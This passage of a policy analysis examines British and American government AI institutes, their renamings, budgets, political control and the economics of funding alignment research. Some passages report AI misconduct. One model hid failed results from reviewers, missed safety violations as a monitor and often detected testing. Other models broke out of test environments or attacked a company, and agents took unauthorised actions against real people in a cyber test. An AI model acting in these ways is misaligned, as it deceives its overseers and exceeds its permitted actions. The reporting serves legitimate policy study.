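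Plans for expanding the centre would mostly increase its measurement work, because that is what the government has asked it to do. IFP's $84 million plan puts $52 million directly into four kinds of work. About $38 million of that would pay for developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. Only $3.5 million would go on bringing in frontier expertise, which includes working with outside researchers on interpretability and control. The White House wanted to spend its proposed $16 million increase on faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress.

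Limited model access and computing power alone can't explain why government institutes publish so little interpretability research. Academics generally have less access to unreleased models than AISI does, and often too little computing power, yet interpretability was the largest category in Silva's count of safety papers at academic conferences.

The work of smaller institutes doesn't show whether limited resources determine their research priorities. Australia opened its AI security centre only in 2026, and a new institute will probably start with automated tests whatever it hopes to do later. Singapore's government has backed a list of research priorities that includes alignment, but organising a list takes far fewer people than doing the research. The EU's AI Office has a law to enforce, so it might not do much alignment research even if it had AISI's staff.

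AISI's extra £120 million should provide a clearer test of whether limited capacity has held back its alignment research, if its mandate stays the same while its budget grows. HM Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, which could include alignment but doesn't guarantee funding for it. If AISI rebuilds its theoretical work, that would support the capacity explanation. If the money goes almost entirely to harder tests, a lack of funds was probably not what limited alignment research.

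## How political decisions change government research priorities

Elected politicians can change a government institute's mandate and budget. They can also rename it, choose who runs it, and help or hinder its dealings with AI companies and other governments. American politicians have used most of these powers since 2024. British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, but then let it do more alignment research than before.

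### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its first mandate was to develop science-based benchmarks for assessing risk, promote best practices and guide responsible innovation, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute's May 2024 strategy started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

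President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept national security central to the institute's work, telling it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

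By March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

None of them mentions safety. Two are about security, but the others are about commerce and international competition.

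CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, in autumn 2026, when Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he also backed industry self-regulation and promised to preserve America's lead over China. According to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026), technology executives signed a voluntary framework for policing themselves.

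| Subject | 2024 | From June 2025 | From autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | In the name and central to the strategy | No longer in the name | No change |
| Standards | Benchmarks and best practices | Voluntary standards, now in the name | No change |
| National security | One concern among several | The main reason for testing | No change |
| Other countries | Work with allies | Tests of adversaries' models and support for American AI abroad | No change |

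The 2026 change has so far altered only the institute's vocabulary, whereas the 2025 change altered its purpose. Purdue University's partner page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, still describes CAISI as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST now uses the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

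### Did the research change too?

After the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, much of its work was still evaluation and standards. Before the change, it drafted guidance on preventing misuse and tested the biology and cyber skills of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Afterwards, it wrote guidance on benchmarks, studied how agents cheat on tests and attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses.

The small sample of government publications contains no American alignment research from before or after the change, so Lutnick doesn't seem to have ended an alignment programme, at least not one that had published anything. But the earlier mandate to advance the science of AI safety could have included one, especially with Paul Christiano on the staff. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks made such a programme much harder to justify.

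The government's new concern with adversaries' AI systems led CAISI to publish several evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

Political decisions can also affect how much of the research the public sees. In November 2024 the institute published its tests of an American frontier model, but by June 2026 Senator Budd was asking about a reported order to stop publishing such findings. If that order existed, politicians affected what the public learned from the research more than what the researchers studied.

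CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with companies to fit Lutnick's directives. CAISI then signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, along with research on AI security. Pre-deployment testing therefore continued after the mandate changed, and CAISI extended it to more companies.

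The two newest publications on NIST's site have "super intelligence" or "SI" in their titles, but their subjects would have suited CAISI just as well. One is the draft guidance on measuring uplift, and the other covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. These could include a model breaking out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did, so this work may bring CAISSI closer to studying loss of control than its mandate suggests. But research takes longer to change than a center's name, and two months of publications are too few to show a new direction.

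The international network also changed its name, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". In February 2026 NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the network in November 2024, although CAISI only got that name seven months later. NIST also said CAISI wanted the network's practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But the network had already run joint tests of AI agents under its old name and later wrote guidance on testing, so the new name better describes what its members had in common.

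### Who runs the American centre

In October 2026, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

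Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That is probably why Budd sent his June questions about its publications to them, even though the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. In October, Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar" to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead in the technology.

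The move could make CAISSI's work more influential. If the White House must decide in a few days who may use a new model, the people who tested it should take part in the decision. But CAISSI is too small to do much of both urgent and long-term work, so its staff may spend more time on urgent questions about particular models and less on measurement problems that take years to solve.

### Britain's change of name

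AISI's origins were political too. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He told The Star that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". That November he announced the institute at an international summit on AI safety.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a new team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

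AISI kept working on alignment, although a strict reading of "security" in its new name would suggest that this work was ending. It announced in March that it would work on solutions as well as measurement, published its Alignment Team's plan in May, and opened the Alignment Project's grant programme in July. It also continued to study people's attachment to chatbots.

The new name didn't cause this growth. Geoffrey Irving had joined in 2024 with a long-standing interest in debate, so AISI had probably begun planning some of the alignment work before the name changed. The new name didn't hinder the work either, because AISI could describe alignment as security research without changing what its researchers did. A model that steals its own weights or sabotages a company's code is a security problem even if no criminal told it to.

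### The White House and AISI's access to models

Another government can also affect what an institute studies. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that the administration had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

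By 9 September, AISI had missed its usual chance to test a new Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this had never happened before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presents it as Anthropic's own choice.

On 24 September, Politico offered another explanation, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official says in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared them with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".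 Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more partners access as quickly as possible.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that companies could again share unreleased models with AISI, and called this a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models, a departure from the self-regulation Trump had backed in September.

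Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's on 11 October. It does not measure how long AISI went without any particular model. AISI waited longer for Mythos 5.1, since at least 32 days passed between the first reports that Anthropic had withheld it and the report that the White House had relented.

AISI's research agenda did not change. By the end of November the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and sent the Prime Minister unflattering results. But the episode gives AISI a reason to do more research that doesn't depend on early access, such as alignment theory and work on open-weight models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest tools for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They also think AISI could act as an honest broker between countries because it belongs to neither the United States nor China, the two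 AI superpowers.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Researchers also influence politicians. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they told him there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. This was an unusually direct statement about alignment from a body that spends much of its time on misuse.

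The directors were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Some of their evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

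In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought. This is a problem for companies that plan to use AI to supervise AI. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so it could behave differently, and possibly worse, in real use.

The letter also covered cyberattacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with about 5.3 times for doubling every five months.

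Burnham had AISI publish the letter the next day, and he set out his response to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Besides the principles on control and independent checks, he wanted developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He also wanted AI to serve science and medicine and to be kept out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair.

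Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Straits Times reports that he conceded the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November. AISI is due to publish its proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, about two weeks after Burnham spoke to MPs. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Preparing the standards and sharing expertise will both take up staff time, and both favour standards and testing over long-term alignment research.

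### Where Britain's new money is going

The October 2026 package that included AISI's extra £120 million was worth about £600 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists items totalling £621 million. The National Cyber Security Centre will also get an unspecified amount to expand in Manchester.

| Item | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory and countermeasures | £165 million | 27% |
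| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| Investment in British companies using AI | £60 million | 10% |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | 10% |
| Local AI work led by regional mayors | £30 million | 5% |
| Research on AI's economic impact | £23 million | 4% |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | 3% |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | £15 million | 2% |

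None of the items is specifically for alignment. AISI's share could pay for some alignment work, and perhaps the £60 million for research and procurement could too. Together these make up 29% of the package, but alignment will almost certainly get much less. Another programme the size of the £27 million Alignment Project would take about 4% of the package.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money will pay for tests of frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for the protection of public services such as schools and hospitals. The government has not published how much is for testing or whether any is for alignment. Some of the October money may be part of these larger sums, so adding them could count it twice.

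The government budgeted heavily for defence against attacks, but it announced both sets of funding before AISI's directors wrote their letter warning about alignment, so neither was a response to it. The next spending decisions will better show whether the warning changed the government's priorities.

### How much does politics explain?

Ministers have to justify spending to voters, which is easier when people can see the risk. A cyberattack that takes a government service offline needs much less explanation than a flaw in the theory of debate. This fits Lutnick's focus on "demonstrable risks" and Britain's spending on biosecurity and cyber defence.

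Over the autumn, Burnham changed how he described the dangers of AI. In September, MPs asked him about them after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". By the end of November, he was warning that AI could build itself without human control.

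The letter was one reason for this, and recent attacks were another. The week before Burnham spoke to the committee, an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said AI had probably assisted it. The country's cyber centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks involved people misusing AI, whereas the letter was mainly about models that people might be unable to control. Burnham raised both at the same hearing, and seeing an attack disrupt services probably made MPs more willing to listen to a warning about a less visible danger.

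Loss of control is also becoming easier to demonstrate. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. If governments prefer demonstrable risks, incidents like this should lead them to give more priority to control and alignment research, even if their mandates don't change.

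Politics explains the differences between the British and American institutes better than their similarities. Both tested models for dangerous capabilities before and after their names changed, and under governments of different parties. Britain's AISI has operated under three prime ministers, and its 2025 agenda was still in place under the third. The American centre's interest in Chinese models and its reported silence about frontier models are much easier to trace to particular officials.

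The word "security" alone explains little, since AISI expanded its alignment research under that name. How closely politicians define the work seems to matter more. AISI wrote its own agenda, within broad limits, and chose to include alignment. CAISI works from a short list of tasks that follows the commerce secretary's instructions, and two White House officials help manage it. Two institutes are too few to prove this, and AISI also has far more money, which may explain some of the difference.

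### Is a security focus too narrow?

The main argument for a narrow focus is that an institute is more likely to survive an election if it avoids subjects that divide the parties. Parties disagree about bias, speech and how much to regulate companies, but few politicians oppose stopping terrorists from making a biological weapon. The American institute survived an election under a new name and kept its testing role.

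A narrow remit also helps AISI make good use of its limited staff. If it tried to cover discrimination, jobs and every other effect of AI, it might cover them all badly, and other public bodies already work on several of those subjects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry that tests and certifies AI systems, but they acknowledge that this would go beyond its job as a security research body and would need a deliberate decision by politicians.

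Critics can reply that people harmed by a biased or addictive AI system deserve government research as much as people harmed by a hacker. Companies and academics publish very little about addiction to AI or the loss of skills, so if governments don't study these subjects either, hardly anyone will.

A government that waits until a risk is demonstrable may also start too late, because theoretical research can take years. AISI's directors said in their letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Testing today's models can't provide that evidence, and a mandate limited to demonstrable risks leaves little room for research that might.

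A focus on national security can also make cooperation harder. The White House asked companies to withhold models from an ally because it wanted to secure American systems first. The request was reasonable from Washington's point of view, but it delayed independent tests that could have found flaws affecting both countries. Secrecy does similar harm, because outside researchers can't check or build on findings that a government keeps to itself.

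AISI's broad interpretation of security avoids some of these problems because it includes loss of control and parts of the research on how AI affects people. But AISI can keep this interpretation only as long as ministers allow it. They could end its alignment research by asking for more tests instead, without changing the institute's name or cutting its budget.

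## The case for governments paying for research that companies neglect

When AISI studies alignment, the government is spending public money on a problem that some of the world's richest companies already work on. The economic argument for this is that a company pays for research only when it expects to benefit, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to other people.

### Public goods and spillovers

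A published proof about AI debate is a public good, since many people can use it at once and its author can't easily exclude those who haven't paid. A published test fits that definition less well because it loses value if developers train on its questions.

Research also has spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for it. A company weighs only its own costs and gains, so it does less research than would be best for everyone. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) made this argument about research in general.

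In a hypothetical case, a safety method costs 10 to develop and is worth 6 to each of five companies, any of which can copy it once it exists. A company that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none does, even though the total benefit is 30.

| Who pays | Gain to each company that pays | Gain to each company that doesn't | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
| One company pays 10 | −4 | 6 | 20 |
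| Two companies pay 5 each | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All five pay 2 each | 4 | – | 20 |
| The government pays 10 | – | 6 | 20 |

The total gain is 20 whoever pays, but each company would rather the others paid. They could solve this with a contract under which nothing happens unless all five pay. Each would then choose between gaining 4 and gaining nothing, and would probably sign. But a company might hold out for a smaller share of the cost by pretending the method was worth little to it, and a sixth company could arrive later and copy the method for free.

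If the government pays, taxpayers lose 10 and the companies gain 30, which is hard to defend when the companies are rich. A levy of 2 on each company would fund the same method without using taxpayers' money.

The case for public money is stronger when the public benefits too. Suppose a more ambitious method costs 40 and is worth 30 to the five companies together and 20 to everyone else, because it prevents accidents. The companies would not fund it even if they could agree perfectly on how to share the cost, because together they would lose 10. It would still be worth building, because the total benefit of 50 exceeds the cost.

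Now suppose that the first method also improves one company's product and is therefore worth 12 to that company. The company builds it without help and gains 2. A government grant of 10 would save the company money without producing anything new. Economists call this crowding out, and it is the most direct objection to public funding.

A government can't observe these values, and a company that expects to gain 12 has good reason to claim that it expects 6. Funders try to deal with this by setting conditions on their grants. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that would not otherwise happen. Few applicants would admit that they could manage without the money, so the fund probably does more to prevent crowding out by accepting applications only from academic institutions and non-profits.

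### Which safety research pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a rough guide to which kinds of safety research companies will neglect.

| Research | What the developer gains | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Making answers more accurate | A better product | Users |
| Safeguards against misuse | Fewer scandals, and a better case for releasing the model | Possible victims |
| Shared tests | Little advantage, because rivals can use them too | Buyers, regulators and other developers |
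| Alignment theory | Perhaps nothing for years | Any developer that can use the result |
| Multi-agent safety | Unclear, because several companies' systems may cause the harm together | Anyone affected by AI agents |
| Findings that embarrass the developer | Often a loss | Users, regulators and rivals |

Training on human feedback pays for itself, as early AI assistants showed. Multi-agent safety research brings companies little financial return, and the IAPS count included no company papers on it.

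Unlike the other items in the table, embarrassing findings can have negative value to the developer. A company won't look for something it would prefer not to find just because the project costs less or the bill is split more fairly, which is an argument for paying someone independent to look.

Companies do more of this work than the table implies. Anthropic gave other researchers its set of deliberately flawed models, Google DeepMind does theoretical work on debate, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. Companies can benefit from providing some public goods, because a reputation for candour can help them recruit researchers and win over regulators.

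The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which companies or countries can collaborate at little risk to themselves. These areas include risk thresholds and incident reporting, which the paper compares to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Such work gives a company little advantage over its competitors, so it is easy to share, but each company also has little reason to pay for it.

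#### When the fix already exists

Bengio and colleagues also argue that market incentives failed to prevent some prominent AI incidents of the previous year. Researchers had predicted these incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk. More than 100 people contributed to the document, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, so the argument doesn't come only from the industry's critics.

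However, it is better evidence for regulation than for research grants. If developers already know how to prevent a harm and don't do it, more research won't help much. On sexual abuse images, for example, Bengio and colleagues consider the science fairly mature and say that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Only the last clearly calls for more research. They want stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

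The case for grants is stronger for problems that nobody can reliably solve. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of testing models that can tell they are being tested and checking the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI. Many of the contributors work in the field and could benefit from more funding, but both problems also appear in AISI's test results.

### The Alignment Project

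Britain's most direct attempt to fund neglected alignment research is AISI's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists public, commercial and philanthropic backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, the public funder UK Research and Innovation, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences.

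In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders joined. According to AISI, the new money came to £12 million and brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

The project offers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for experiments that most academics couldn't otherwise afford. Through the project, private investors also offer venture capital to companies that want to sell alignment products. The economic argument gives little reason to subsidise those companies, since a product that customers will buy can attract investors without help, but the venture capital isn't public money.

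Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. AISI pays successful applicants monthly in arrears and requires reports on agreed milestones. These terms protect taxpayers, but milestones suit experiments better than mathematical proofs, because mathematicians can't easily predict when they will make progress. Payment in arrears is also hard on small teams without savings, although AISI can pay in advance in exceptional cases.

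AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, or fewer than 8%. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. The number of applications suggests that many researchers would work on alignment if somebody paid them, though it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

#### What it funds

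ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists complexity theory and benchmark design among the Alignment Project's priorities. The project says it chose areas because it thought AI safety researchers underrated them. If the institute's judgement is right, this is a sensible way to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

Three of the projects show how well the choices fit the argument:

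- **A different kind of AI system.** LawZero, a non-profit, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The team trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
- **Rules and incentives for AI.** Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. They also want to know whether choosing what a system remembers or forgets could help control it.
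- **More predictable training.** Physicists at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer training towards safer models.

Companies would have little reason to pay for the first two projects in the near term. LawZero's design competes with the models companies already sell, and the economists' results would be available to everyone. The Stanford project is a mixed case because the team will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster. If it does, companies would have paid for that part themselves, and the grant might speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

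Officials may also choose badly because they favour what they know. Many of the Alignment Project's suggested questions are about scalable oversight and debate, and the project acknowledges that this reflects what AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on, not which areas matter most. Applicants could propose other subjects, and the three projects above suggest that AISI considered subjects beyond these.

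Personal ties are another risk in a small field. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the project's advisory board. This doesn't show that he influenced the award, and AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. But a fund that often chooses between its advisers' colleagues needs clear rules about who takes part in each decision.

The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research, but the funding is clearly not steady. In February, the AI Security Institute promised a second round that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A researcher deciding whether to leave cryptography for alignment would want to know that funding will still be available in three years.

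#### Can the companies steer it?

OpenAI contributed even though, on a simple reading of the theory, it would not have, since it could have read the results for free. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. The contribution was also small for a company of OpenAI's size and brought good publicity.

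AISI probably made it easier for companies to share the cost by choosing the topics and recruiting the reviewers first. Here, public money attracted private money instead of replacing it. Some free-riding remains, since Google DeepMind works on debate and could use the results but is not among the listed backers. It does contribute in another way, by publishing research that others can use.

Companies that pay for research may want a say in it. Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects AISI chose, and there is no sign that it has. But influence could be more subtle. AISI may want OpenAI to contribute again, and it depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models. Applicants might avoid proposing research that would embarrass a backer, even if the backer would not mind.

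Joint funding therefore suits alignment theory much better than investigations of particular companies' models, because alignment theory threatens nobody's reputation. AISI could pay for those investigations entirely with public money.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose and stop projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

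The programme uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For a power grid, the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. An AI system would search for a control program and a proof that the program stays within the limit, and a small, trusted piece of software would then check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. They would still have to get the specification right, because a proof does not cover dangers that the specification leaves out.

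ARIA originally hoped to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its actions in this way. Companies have little reason to develop such a system on their own if it would restrict their products, so the plan was a good candidate for public funding.

#### The cancelled £18 million

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit that would develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then cancelled the award shortly before the deadline.

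ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had found each new frontier model more capable than he expected. He thought companies' general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary abilities "by default", and that he would probably have rejected every proposal. In terms of the example, he had thought the method was worth 6 to any one company and then realised it was worth 12.

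ARIA misjudged what companies would do in less than two years, as critics of public funding can point out, but it noticed the mistake before spending the £18 million. A funder that had already signed a long contract could not have done that. Trying to use up a budget is a common reason for funding weak projects, and ARIA doesn't do this either. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows that it spent £152 million of a permitted £184 million.

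ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs and gave up on the gatekeeper plan, at least for now. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis therefore gives priority to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

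A programme that began as a way to keep advanced AI under control is now closer to defence against hackers, which governments already favour. It is also less clear that companies neglect this work, since banks and power companies will pay for secure software. But each would rather buy a finished product than fund free tools that its competitors can use, so the case for public funding still applies to the tools.

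There are few results so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited proposals until July 2026 to build and verify security-critical software and to try to break it.

#### Could safety research speed up AI?

Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's tools to train their next models. He argued that both sides would benefit, because models better at proofs would make the tools more useful. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than an ordinary test, since a proof has to cover every case, not only the ones a tester thought of.

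People who want AI development to slow down would see this as a reason not to fund the programme. Spillovers can be harmful as well as helpful. If the method in the first example also sped up AI and did 25 worth of harm to the public, its total value would be 30 − 10 − 25, or −5, and the government should not pay for it.

Nobody can confidently estimate how much this research would help companies build stronger models, but they already spend so much on capabilities that a few million pounds of public money probably changes little. The objection is more serious for ARIA's proof tools and the Stanford optimiser than for research on topics such as detecting sabotage. A funder could reasonably ask applicants how their work would affect capabilities and prefer projects that companies would not use to build stronger models.

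#### The chair who joined Anthropic

In September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic managing relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep both roles, but The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation from ARIA five days later.

ARIA said a government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. But ARIA also held a commercial licence for Anthropic's products. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA, and nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

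Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs forced him out. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still asked to see the assessments that had cleared him.

ARIA's decisions could also affect Anthropic in ways unrelated to the licence, because ARIA pays for tools that could help Anthropic train models and decides which research to leave to companies. Programme directors make most of those choices, but the board scrutinises them. Even if Clifford had withdrawn from every relevant discussion, critics could have questioned any decision that helped his employer.

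Clifford's departure doesn't end the risk of conflicts of interest, because ARIA needs people who understand frontier AI, and many of them work for AI companies or may do so later. ARIA's board also includes an executive from Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, and its outside advisers include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave ARIA less able to predict what companies will do, and it already got that wrong with the £18 million. Publishing its conflict assessments would have a much smaller downside.

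### Who should hand out the money?

AISI had already been giving grants for some time when Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November 2026 that it should not become a research funder. Their worry about overstretching its staff has some basis. AISI assigned shortlisted applicants a staff member to help improve their proposals over about four weeks, and its alignment team offers advice throughout each project.

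That help also makes AISI's grants unusual. A mathematician who has never worked on AI may need someone to explain which version of a problem matters. A general science funder could pay the mathematician but might not be able to provide that explanation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not object to public funding itself. They suggest that AISI and ARIA partner on one or more "big bets", such as tracing what AI agents do, with AISI setting the research agenda. AISI would advise on priorities and lend its technical teams. This would take some staff time but spare AISI much of the administration. Alignment might then have to compete with ARIA's other interests, and its Safeguarded AI programme has already moved towards cybersecurity.

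Money is less of a constraint than expertise. The department responsible for AISI and ARIA has £58.5 billion for public research and development over the four years to March 2030, according to DSIT (2026). The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI total £86 million, or about 0.15% of that, even though the total includes some private money and both programmes began before the four-year period.

#### Can philanthropy fill the gap?

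Philanthropists can pay for public goods too, and they don't have to persuade voters. But the Alignment Project's £15 million, about $20 million, looked large by their standards when it opened. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

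Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised $160 million to Resolution alone in 2026. If donors will pay that much for alignment theory, a government grant for the same work may only replace their money, as it can replace a company's.

But when a field depends on one large donor, researchers whose ideas that donor rejects have few other places to go. The government can be useful as a second funder even if it is no better at choosing projects. Some work also needs more than money. A philanthropist can't give researchers classified information about attackers, and would find it harder than AISI to persuade several governments and rival companies to share the cost of a project.

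#### Why should one country pay?

Like the five companies, governments are tempted to let others pay for this research. If British grants produce a better way to align AI, the United States and China can use it without paying, and the companies that gain most will probably be American. The first Alignment Project grants went to teams in eight countries, so some of the research jobs they fund are outside Britain.

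Canada and Australia have shared some of the cost, but a country that expects to suffer from badly aligned AI may find the research worth funding even without partners. Larger economies have more to lose and therefore more reason to pay, so by that logic the United States should be the biggest public funder.

CAISSI's mandate, however, does not allow for alignment grants, and the DARPA research programme in the White House's 2025 plan was only a recommendation. The National Science Foundation funds AI research in general. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power and data instead of choosing problems for them. This reduces the risk that officials will pick the wrong problems, but it also lets researchers use the computing power to make AI more capable, which companies already have strong reasons to fund.

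## Whether government and company priorities converged between 2024 and 2026

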